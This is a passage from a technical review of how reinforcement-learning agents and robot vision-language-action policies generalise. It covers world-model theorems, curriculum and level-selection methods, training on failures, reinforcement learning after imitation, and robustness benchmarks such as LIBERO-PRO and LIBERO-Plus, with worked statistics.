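Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do change the environment in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in an MDP without a fixed reward and instead receives a goal, such as reaching the kitchen and switching on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time if the best policy would succeed 90% of the time. If an agent achieves this for all goals up to some depth greater than 1, its policy determines the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) to within a known error. A learned predictor of these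 probabilities is a world model.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky drawer opens with probability P whenever a robot pulls it. The robot must first move left or right, then make ten separate attempts to open the closed drawer. It meets its goal if it moves left and succeeds at most k times, or moves right and succeeds more than k times. Once it has moved, it cannot influence the number of successes, so it should choose the more probable alternative. If P = 0.6, the chance of at most five successes is 0.37, so for k = 5 the robot should move right. The chance of at most six is 0.62, so for k = 6 it should move left. An observer who does not know P can try each value of k, see that the robot switches at 6, and estimate P as 6/10. The robot never has to touch the drawer, because the observer needs to see only its first move.

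A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less probable alternative as long as this is at least half as probable as the other. It can then switch at k = 5, 6 or 7, which gives estimates between 0.5 and 0.7. More attempts give a more precise estimate. Each attempt adds two subgoals (get to the closed drawer and pull, then obtain the required result) and the opening move adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For depth N, the error is at most

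√( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P = 0.5, this gives the following values.

| Goal depth N | Failure rate δ | Largest error in P |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate probabilities if the bound on its failures holds for sufficiently long goals. The result is weaker for rare events. For an event with probability 0.01, a goal depth of 51 and no failures, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself. A robot could therefore meet the standard without having learned that a wine glass slips from its grip one time in a hundred.

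The argument fails for agents that handle only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If pulling opens the drawer more often than pushing, the agent should pull, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. If all actions are equally likely to work, every choice is optimal, however high or low that chance is. Richens and colleagues used environments like this to prove that an optimal policy for immediate goals puts no limits on any single transition probability. The either-or goals reveal more because the agent has to judge how often one action will succeed over many attempts, not just whether it is better than another.

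They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. With goals of depth 50, however, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Because these agents learned a model and planned with it, the test shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it isn't evidence that agents trained without a model contain one.

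The theorem assumes a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, an agent that sees the full state, and a deterministic policy. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to environments with irreversible changes, such as a kitchen where glasses can break.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. Policies may act partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. Allowing randomness loosens the bound. For P = 0.5, depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.4, the largest error rises from 0.13 to about 0.28. The paper also shows that, for policies without randomness,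 simpler goals are enough, such as either opening the drawer several times in a row or failing to open it several times in a row.

Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that even a robot without any sensors would need to know P. The goals concern the true state of the drawer and have no deadline, so a robot that moves at random will eventually make all its attempts, and only the choice between left and right requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals instead concern what the robot observes, and may fail if delay is undesirable. Delay is nearly always undesirable in a real household, so this part of the extension may not apply there.

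Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs to know less to reach new goals in one environment than to adapt when the environment changes. Suppose an agent in the storeroom knows exactly how likely each combination of heater and fan states is to come next, given the current combination and the agent's action. This is enough to plan for any goal there, but it does not determine which device controls the other at a given moment, so the agent could choose badly once a technician forces the fan. A robot's success with a hundred instructions in one kitchen is therefore weak evidence that it will cope when someone changes how the kitchen works.

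### The debate over world models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Richens and colleagues summarise his position as holding that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently through loops of perception and action without explicitly representing the world. Many capable agents have been developed without a built-in world model, which seems to support him. Richens and colleagues answer that a sufficiently general agent must have learned such a model implicitly, so leaving it out of the design does not avoid the difficulty of learning it.

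The answer is sound for the goals in the theorem, but many ordinary goals are easier. To open the sticky drawer eventually, a robot can keep pulling until it opens. This works for any P above zero, so the robot doesn't need to know P. The either-or goals rule out this approach because the robot must commit to left or right before it sees any result. Brooks's view therefore seems most convincing where failed attempts do little harm and the agent can see what happened, and least convincing where the agent has to judge its chances in advance, as when it must decide whether to carry a tray of glasses down a wet staircase.

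The theorem also concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent reaches its decisions. A huge table that listed the right first move for every goal would satisfy it, although nothing in the table would resemble a prediction. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent that works entirely by reflex, as Brooks proposed, could therefore still contain a world model in their sense. Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still loosely defined and has been applied to learned simulators, video generators and even policies.

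Researchers have to experiment on a network to find out whether it uses the information it contains. Richens and Everitt describe an example from 2022, in which a language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in training, so the network was evidently using the representation. However, a representation of the current position is less than a model that predicts the results of actions.

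The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that the best controller always responds to the same state with the same action. The theorem is often cited as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it proves much less, because a controller that takes the same action in every state would also fit the theorem's description.

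Both of the newer theorems assume that an agent has the required competence and derive what it must have learned, so they do not show that any particular training method produces such an agent. An agent may also do well on a limited set of tests without having learned a full model, because passing them does not establish low regret under all local interventions or a low failure rate on all long goals.

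The theorems do not imply that developers should build a causal graph into the agent. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared world models with and without such a graph. When the models saw the full state, the version without a graph predicted equally well out of distribution. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden and when the environment's layout changed. But learning robust causal structure from correlated, low-level sensor readings was intractable in practice when the training data contained a limited number of interventions.

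## Choosing training data and methods for situations that will differ

An agent can learn only from the situations it is trained on, so a developer first has to decide how many situations to collect or simulate and how they should vary. Later decisions, such as whether to train on failures or continue with reinforcement learning, can only partly make up for a poor choice of situations.

### How many contexts, and of what kind

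Procgen agents need thousands of levels because a network that trains on a few hundred can learn to tell them apart. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of mazes in which blue tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only the tiles next to it. One training maze also has a shortcut along black tiles. An agent that recognises this maze from its first view can ignore the blue tiles and take the shortcut, but it will go wrong in any new maze that starts with the same view.

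To see how common this is, they trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and used a simple linear classifier to guess the current level from the network's internal activations. The classifier was right 49% of the time, against 0.5% for random guessing. They relate this to an earlier bound on the generalisation gap,

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I / n ),

where n is the number of training levels and returns lie between −D/2 and D/2. I is the mutual information between the policy and the levels, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities reveal about which level it is in. If they reveal it completely and all levels are equally common, I = ln n. With returns between −5 and 5, the gap is then at most 2.3 for 200 levels and 0.43 for 10,000. The bound covers only new levels from the same source.

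Training an agent in more contexts helps it generalise more than adding data from the same context. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on collections of automatically checked reasoning problems and tested them on 50 kinds of problem not used in training. Adding new kinds of problem to the training consistently raised the test scores. Adding more problems of the same kinds was not enough, although a single kind can supply an unlimited number of them.

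But training in one world can be enough if the new worlds work the same way. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language-model agents to answer questions by searching a single fictional world. They did about as well in newly generated worlds that shared no facts with it, including one ten times larger. They also searched more as questions got harder, in much the same way as before, so they had evidently learned how to search rather than just memorised answers. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns that language-model agents' performance often collapses when the rules change, meaning the available actions, their effects or what the agent can observe. It therefore distinguishes adding worlds with different rules from adding tasks or attempts under the same rules. Developers should vary in training whatever will differ in use.

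### Randomising the simulator and selecting levels

In a simulator, the easiest way to vary contexts is domain randomisation, which draws settings such as friction, mass or the slope of the ground at random from ranges the developer chooses. If the real values lie inside those ranges, the real robot has to interpolate rather than extrapolate. Randomising a setting also stops the agent from using it as a false clue. For example, an agent can't learn "run to the right" instead of "get the coin" if the coin may be anywhere.

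Wide ranges, however, can include levels that are far too hard, where every attempt fails and the agent learns little. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width. A run succeeds if the robot covers a set distance without falling. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, first on mild random terrain and then on regular stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured terrain that none of the methods used in training.

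| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, uniform | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Difficulty follows success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Selected by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |

A robot trained on easy ground has an advantage on mild test terrain. But uniform randomisation also did significantly worse than the best method at full difficulty, on every robot, even though its training used exactly that kind of terrain.

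The last row of the table uses a score called learnability to choose levels. *DiscoGen* (2026) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describe the method behind it, Sampling for Learnability, which works as follows:

1. Generate a large batch of random levels.
2. Run the current policy several times on each level and record its success rate p.
3. Give each level the score p(1 − p).
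4. Train the policy on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and new random ones.
5. Return to step 1 from time to time, because the scores change as the policy improves.

A level that the agent always or never solves scores 0, one that it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and one that it solves half the time gets the maximum of 0.25. The rule can't distinguish a half-learned skill from luck, though. A corridor that ends in two unmarked doors keeps the maximum score for ever, although the agent has nothing to learn there. (Gilewicz and colleagues used a variant that stores high-scoring levels and replays them.)

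*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy. The method makes a trial update and divides the squared change in the network's weights by the step size α. For a small step along the gradient g, the weights change by αg and the expected return on that level rises by about α|g|², which equals the score. On unseen levels of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the method averaged 0.964 over the middle half of its scores, compared with 0.808 for the strongest earlier method. Yuan and colleagues offer the derivation only as motivation, since real updates are not such simple gradient steps. Estimating g from a few runs also adds noise, which makes its square larger, so this score too can favour levels where the outcome is mostly luck.

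A simpler rule did best overall on the robots. It gives each terrain a difficulty setting, raises it one step when at least half of the robots succeed, and lowers it when they cover on average less than half the distance they were told to walk. The rule was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons, more than any other method. It also requires no stored levels or scores, while methods that replay stored levels used a fifth to a quarter of their simulated steps for scoring. Methods that train a second agent to help find useful levels took nearly twice as long to run. Most of them did poorly except on one robot, Spot, where all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of each other on mild random terrain.

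On three of the five robots, the method that performed best on mild random terrain did not perform best on structured terrain, so a developer who tested only on mild random terrain would have picked the wrong method for structured terrain. All these methods choose among terrains the simulator can produce. Here the ground was always rigid, so none of them could prepare a robot for loose sand.

### When selection changes what the agent learns

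Selecting which levels to train on also changes how often the agent meets each kind. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on these methods, describes an agent that navigates to a treasure room and must then eat either an apple or a banana. The right fruit depends on the level. The agent can't tell which fruit is right, but the banana is right more often.

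Suppose the banana is right in 70% of levels. An agent that always eats the banana succeeds 70% of the time, which is the best it can do. A common selection rule picks levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and what the agent achieves. This agent has regret only in apple levels, so the rule will mostly choose those. Once apple levels make up more than half of training, the agent does better in training by switching to the apple, and its success rate in the original mix of levels falls to 30%.

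A developer who knows the true proportions can make a correction, but developers rarely know them outside toy problems. Garcin and colleagues' method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), requires only a starting set of levels from the intended source. It trains a generative model on these levels, creates new ones by blending pairs of them, and selects from both the original and generated levels. In a grid world designed to expose the problem, DRED achieved 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels and two to three times as much on harder variants. The generated levels still differed somewhat from the real ones and did most harm early in training, so DRED increases their share gradually. If the starting set omits an important kind of situation, blending its levels is unlikely to supply it.

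### What to mix into a robot's training

Nobody can generate real kitchens by the thousand, so robot developers supplement scarce recordings with other kinds of data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Such a model can train on text and images as well as on robot actions. Its training mixture included:

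- about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots of the kind used in the tests;
- recordings from stationary robots placed in many other homes;
- earlier recordings from other types of robot;
- web data, such as image captions, questions about pictures and the locations of objects;
- pictures labelled with the next sensible step, for example an unmade bed with "pick up the pillow";
- demonstrations in which a person talked the robot through a task.

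When it runs, the model writes a short instruction for the next step and then generates one second of movement to carry it out. Web data can therefore help it decide where a shirt belongs, and recordings from other robots can help it pick the shirt up. The company tested how much these sources mattered by training versions of the model without some of them.

| Training data | Success at cleaning tasks | Success with unfamiliar objects |
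|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

These figures are averages over parts of a task, such as the share of objects that ended up in the right place, so they don't measure how often the robot finished a whole job. The columns also come from different tasks. With unfamiliar objects, the robot only had to put a named item in a drawer, which probably explains why the full model did better there. Removing the web data hardly changed scores on the cleaning tasks but lowered them by 20 points on unfamiliar objects.

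Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance in new homes rose steadily, and at about 100 homes it nearly matched that of a version trained on data from the test homes themselves. This is encouraging, since a company can afford to record in 100 homes. But the rest of the training mixture stayed the same, including recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, so a developer with only the data from 100 homes should expect worse performance.

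The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports that the robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in new homes in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. The recipe therefore helps with new rooms, objects and combinations of them. Physical Intelligence did not intend it to produce new skills, and a robot that has never folded anything shouldn't be expected to fold a shirt, however many homes it has been in.

### Whether to train on failures

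Most robot demonstrations, like the kart driver's laps, show no recoveries from mistakes. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, add the policy's own mistakes to its training. For tasks with a simulated arm, their method, Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), has five steps:

1. Train π0.5 on 1,500 successful runs.
2. Let it attempt the tasks and keep 1,500 of its failures.
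3. Use a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, to correct failed runs, and add 1,000 corrected runs to the training data for success.
4. Train a second action generator on the failures alone. Both generators use the same vision-language model.
5. When the robot acts, steer its movements away from those that the failure generator would produce.

The last step relies on how π0.5 generates a movement, which is to start from random numbers and refine them in several small steps. At each step, the success generator proposes a direction s and the failure generator a direction f. The robot uses

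s − λf, with λ = α(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between s and f, and α sets the overall strength. Successful and failed runs often begin with the same reach towards the object. The two directions then agree, λ is close to 0 and the failure generator has almost no effect. If they are at right angles, λ = α, and if they are opposite, λ = 2α.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the arm with unseen objects and in cluttered scenes, with 75 attempts at each task.

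| Training | Lift an unseen cylinder | Stack cubes amid clutter | Sort unseen fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 14.7% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| With corrected failures | 53.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Full AFIL | 62.7% | 48.0% | 64.0% |

Corrected failures account for most of the improvement. For the cylinder, they raised the number of successes from 11 to 40 out of 75, and steering added another 7. The gain from steering could be chance, but steering also helped on the other two tasks. On a real arm picking up a cube, the same trained model succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with steering and 25 of 50 without.

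The corrected runs also made the training set larger, which could account for part of the gain. When Zheng and colleagues held the total at 1,500 runs on familiar tasks, replacing half the successful runs with corrected failures raised the success rate from 71.3% to 74.0% for stacking cubes, from 39.3% to 46.0% for placing a can and a banana on a plate, and from 60.0% to 82.5% for pulling a cube to a target. They did not repeat this comparison with unseen objects.

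The method resembles DAgger, with a motion planner in place of the human expert. The planner needs the position of every object, which is hard to get in a kitchen. The second generator makes the model about 13% larger and each step about a third slower. Using only half of the failures gave most of the benefit of steering.

Training on failures mainly helps with new states within a task, such as a half-dropped cup. It can't teach the policy to recover from mistakes it never made in training, and the policy can still depend on familiar layouts. Even the full method succeeded only 8.2% of the time on ten long tasks when objects started in different positions.

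### Reinforcement learning after imitation

After imitation, a developer can let the robot practise in a simulator and reward it for success. This teaches the policy to handle states that the demonstrations left out, but it can also discard useful behaviour. If two routes both earn the full reward, a policy that always takes one scores as well as a policy that uses both, so the objective does nothing to preserve the other route.

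*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Uni-TMPO, which tries to keep both. It samples a group of rollouts from the same start with the same instruction, standardises their rewards, and gives each rollout a target probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Training then moves the policy's relative probabilities for these rollouts towards the targets. If the standardised rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4 and β = 1, the targets are 52%, 42% and 6%. The second-best rollout therefore remains likely, but the method can only preserve a successful route if it appears in the sampled group.

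A simulation compared Uni-TMPO with ordinary reward maximisation on a task with a short route to the left of a wall and a longer one to the right. After ordinary reward maximisation, 95% of the successful runs went left, compared with 55% after Uni-TMPO. When the left route was blocked, only the Uni-TMPO policy still reached the target.

Two larger tests used π0.5 and its predecessor π0. In MetaWorld, the policies practised on 45 manipulation tasks with a simulated arm and then attempted five unseen ones. In CALVIN, they practised in three scenes and then attempted sequences of five subtasks in a fourth. The table shows success rates before and after practice. Ma and colleagues tested two versions of reward maximisation, which scored the same.

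| Model and test | Imitation only | Reward maximisation | Uni-TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unseen tasks | 49.9% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| π0.5, unseen tasks | 41.2% | 47.8% | 59.3% |
| π0, unseen scene | 57.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| π0.5, unseen scene | 61.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% |

With π0 in the unseen scene, both versions of reward maximisation ended 2.2 points below the starting policy. The test had 1,000 sequences, so a drop of this size could be chance, but reward maximisation clearly didn't produce the gains seen in the other three cases, which were as large as 17.8 points. The evidence therefore favours reward maximisation after imitation, provided that the developer compares the result with the starting policy on held-out tasks and scenes.

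Language-model agents also need to be tested in environments they weren't trained in. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which scores in the training environments rose during reinforcement learning while scores in unseen environments fell. A developer who tracked only the training environments would have kept training. RLVE's results suggest that a wider range of training environments can counteract this decline.

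Practice helps most when the new task or scene requires skills the agent could have improved in training, or when the agent's usual route is blocked and it still knows another. Practice can't correct a reward that fails to express what people want.

### How much the policy should distinguish

A policy that depends on every detail of its history will soon reach a situation that matches nothing in its training. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study what happens when a policy ignores most of those details. An abstraction sorts histories of observations and actions into groups called abstract states, and the agent treats all histories in a group alike.

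The paper's main example is the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent can't see where it is, and after each move it learns only whether it has come closer to the goal ("warm") or moved away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the test. To do well, it needs to know which way to move but doesn't need to know its exact position.

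Mustakim and Lehnert let the agent remember only its most recent moves and the answers to them. They worked out a table of good actions for every short history that could occur in training, rather than training a network, so lack of practice could not cause mistakes. An agent that remembered one or two steps made many mistakes because it lacked the information to choose a direction. Remembering four steps worked much better. With longer memories the mistakes increased again, because many of the histories far from the goal had never occurred near it, so the agent had to guess. With four possible moves and two possible answers at each step, four steps allow up to 4,096 histories, while eight allow nearly 17 million.

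They also derive a bound on how much return the agent loses in the test. With N abstract states and T training steps, one term is

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1),

which reflects abstract states that the agent has not yet visited. For T = 1,000, this is about 0.01 with 11 abstract states and 0.5 with 1,001. Another term shrinks as N grows, because a finer abstraction loses less information, so an intermediate number is best. The calculation assumes that all patterns of visits to the abstract states are equally likely, which real tasks won't satisfy exactly.

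Garcin and colleagues found something similar in Procgen when they selected levels to minimise the information about the current level in the network's activations. Of all the strategies they tried, this one shrank the generalisation gap the most but produced the worst scores on new levels, because the agents had also lost useful information.

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that a small abstract state space may be necessary for this kind of transfer, and that larger models may not be the answer. This goes further than their proof, which puts an upper limit on the loss. The proof shows that a good small abstraction is enough under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that a large network must fail. They also leave open how an agent should learn the right abstraction. For now, the practical lesson is to remove inputs the task doesn't need, such as an absolute position or an unlimited history,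 and to check on larger versions of the problem that nothing important was removed.

This kind of transfer depends on the rules staying the same. In another of their examples, an agent starts somewhere in a long corridor and sees a sign pointing left or right towards the goal, which it must remember because there are no more signs. If it trains with both signs, it can follow them from any distance. If it trains only with signs that point right, it won't have learned to follow one that points left, but a few more training runs would teach it to.

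Suppose that in the test corridor the goal lies in the opposite direction to the one the sign shows. The training and test problems then conflict, and the bound includes a term for this conflict. Neither a better abstraction nor more practice in the original corridor can remove that term. Mustakim and Lehnert give a more extreme example, in which an agent that has learned long division must navigate. Even unlimited training data and computing power would only make it better at division.

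## Measuring generalisation by changing one thing at a time

A robot may fail in a new kitchen because of the camera angle, the lighting, an unfamiliar mug or the wording of the request, and a tester can't tell which from a low score alone. To find out, the tester can start from a situation the robot handles well and change one thing at a time.

Simulated tests of this kind have become common for VLA policies, mainly because the benchmark used for most of these policies has a weakness. LIBERO, from 2023, has 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training tasks, with the same objects, instructions and goals and only tiny shifts in the starting positions. A policy that has only memorised 40 movements will therefore still show a small generalisation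 gap.

### Building the test

A better test takes five steps:

1. Measure success on the training tasks under training conditions. This is the baseline.
2. List the factors that may change in use, and decide what the robot should do after each change.
3. Change each factor alone and keep everything else fixed.
4. Change factors in pairs, and then all together.
5. Run enough trials to tell a real drop from chance.

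The second step matters because some changes don't alter the correct movement. A robot that replays a memorised movement will still succeed if someone repaints the table, but it will fail if someone moves the bowl. Only changes that require a different movement can distinguish memorisation from generalisation, although the others still show whether the robot's vision works under the new conditions.

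As for the number of trials, suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20. Its success rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 successes in 200, the interval is about 85% to 93%. These are Wilson intervals, which behave well with few trials and with rates near 0% or 100%. For a success rate p in n trials, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

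If the same policy succeeds in only 14 of 20 trials after someone moves the camera, the new interval is 48% to 85%. This overlaps heavily with the old interval, so the 20-point drop could easily be luck. The same drop would be very unlikely to be luck if each condition had 200 trials, with 140 successes after the camera moved.

Testing two policies on exactly the same cases makes a comparison more precise. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) did this on 1,506 tasks, with one attempt per task. When the camera changed, only the new version of one policy solved 71 of the tasks, and only the old version solved 9. If the versions were equally good, each of these 80 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 71 to 9 would be almost impossible. For a second policy the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of any difference.

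### When objects move or the task changes

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO from LIBERO's tasks by restyling the objects, rewording the instructions, moving the objects, replacing the surroundings, or asking for a different task made up of objects and actions from training. They tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open VLA policy from 2024, with 50 episodes per task. The table gives π0.5's success rates in LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each.

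| Suite | Original | Restyled objects | Reworded | New surroundings | Moved objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97% | 97% | 97% | 46% | 38% | 0% |
| Spatial | 98% | 97% | 97% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| Object | 98% | 98% | 96% | 73% | 17% | 1% |
| Long | 93% | 92% | 93% | 46% | 8% | 1% |

The other two policies also averaged above 90% on most of the original suites, but they scored at or near zero in every suite when the researchers moved the objects. All three policies did well when the old movement was still correct, except in new surroundings, and badly when the task required a different movement. In one case, the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and a policy reached for the soup with the same movement as before.

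π0.5's 38% success rate in the Goal suite came entirely from four of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts at those four and never at the other six. Its 500 attempts would normally give a narrow interval, but repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence about other tasks. An interval calculated from the ten task averages runs from about 3% to 73%, so these results can't be used to predict how π0.5 would do on an eleventh task. Testers who want to generalise across tasks need to add tasks rather than only repeat the same ones.

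Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high scores on LIBERO mostly reflect rote memorisation. The results on moved objects support this, but they don't show that these policies are incapable of more than memorisation. In the demonstrations of a given task, the bowl is always in nearly the same place, so "reach for the bowl" and "reach for this spot" fit the training data equally well, like the two readings of the purple sign in the corridor.

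### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded LIBERO into 10,030 test cases with seven kinds of change. The policies train on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, without practice on these changes. The table also includes two newer results from *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). CogACT2 is a small VLA policy that first trained on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, on human hand movements, and on movement targets calculated from still images.

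| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 13.8% | 56.4% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.0% | 31.9% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
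| All cases | 53.6% | 69.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

In 2025, changing the camera view or the robot's starting position lowered success rates the most. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, succeeded in 97.1% of attempts on the unchanged tasks but in only about a third when the arm started in a different pose. CogACT2 has nearly eliminated these drops.

Testing one factor at a time also helps explain a result. Several policies performed surprisingly well when the lighting changed, so Fei and colleagues blacked out the camera images. The policies failed almost completely when all images were black, but three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when only the outside camera's images were black. The camera on the robot's wrist, which records objects from close up, had evidently supplied much of the information they needed. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without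 a wrist camera did much worse when the outside camera moved.

It also helps to split a factor that combines two changes. "Object layout" includes both adding distracting objects and moving the target. The distractors barely reduced several policies' performance, but moving the target reduced it much more, which is consistent with LIBERO-PRO.

The sizes of these drops depend on how large the testers made each change. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. There is no common scale for comparing these movements with a change of tabletop, and *RoboSeed* (2026) likewise warns that the categories differ in difficulty. A tester should therefore choose changes as large as those expected in use, or test several sizes of each. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests several sizes of error in setting up the hardware. At its fourth level of severity,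 a misplaced camera reduced one policy's success on long tasks from 95% to 36%, while a misplaced robot base lowered it by about one percentage point, so anyone installing that policy should focus on placing the camera correctly.

Single changes can make a policy look better than it will be when several things change at once. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% with a new camera view and 75% with a noisy image. If each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, the success rate with both should be

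90% × (60/90) × (75/90) = 50%.

Fei and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT in each condition. The model consistently did worse than the calculation predicted. A noisy image probably does more harm when the view is already unfamiliar.

They then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With new starting positions, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. These results show which problems varied data can fix, but a different test is needed to measure how a policy trained this way handles a kind of change that was absent from its training.

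### Absolute and relative drops

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 tasks for one or two simulated arms under 19 kinds of change, with 200 episodes for each pair of task and change. They compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a much smaller policy that they trained from scratch. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task, made without any of the 19 kinds of change.

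A report must say whether a drop in success is absolute or relative, because the two measures can rank the same drops differently. If the success rate falls from s₀ to s₁, the absolute drop is s₀ − s₁, in percentage points, and the relative drop is (s₀ − s₁)/s₀, the share of successes lost. A fall from 90% to 60% is larger in absolute terms than a fall from 30% to 10% (30 points against 20) but smaller in relative terms (a third of successes lost against two-thirds).

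When Morgan and colleagues reworded the instructions for the two-armed robot, π0.5's success rate fell by 24.0 points in absolute terms and 63.6% in relative terms. The absolute drop is larger than π0.5's average two-armed baseline of 12.6% because the absolute averages leave out tasks with a baseline below 10%, where success has little room to fall. Leaving them out is sensible, but it means that the two figures describe different sets of tasks.

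Relative drops make policies with different baselines easier to compare, but they are unreliable when the baseline is low. With 20 successes in 200 trials, the true baseline success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. Absolute drops can make a weak policy look robust, because a policy that starts at 12% cannot lose more than 12 points. It is best to report the baseline and the new score so that readers can calculate either drop.

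Without any changes, ACT succeeded more often than π0.5, at 29.2% against 21.2% with one arm and 44.5% against 12.6% with two. But changes in appearance, such as new colours, textures or camera positions, reduced ACT's success rate three to four times as much as π0.5's. A developer who compared only the baselines would have chosen ACT, even though it is more sensitive to changes in appearance.

### Policies that ignore their instructions

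Rewording the instructions lowered ACT's score by less than one point, but ACT did just as well when Morgan and colleagues gave it random English words, an instruction for another task, or no instruction at all. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction, which seems the most likely explanation. It can recognise the task from the objects on the table instead. The small drop therefore doesn't show that ACT understands language better than π0.5.

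A tester can expose the problem by changing the instruction in ways that should alter the robot's behaviour.

| New instruction | A policy that follows instructions | A policy that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, reworded | does the task | does the task |
| Blank or random words | has to guess the task | does the original task |
| Another task possible in the same scene | does the new task | does the original task |

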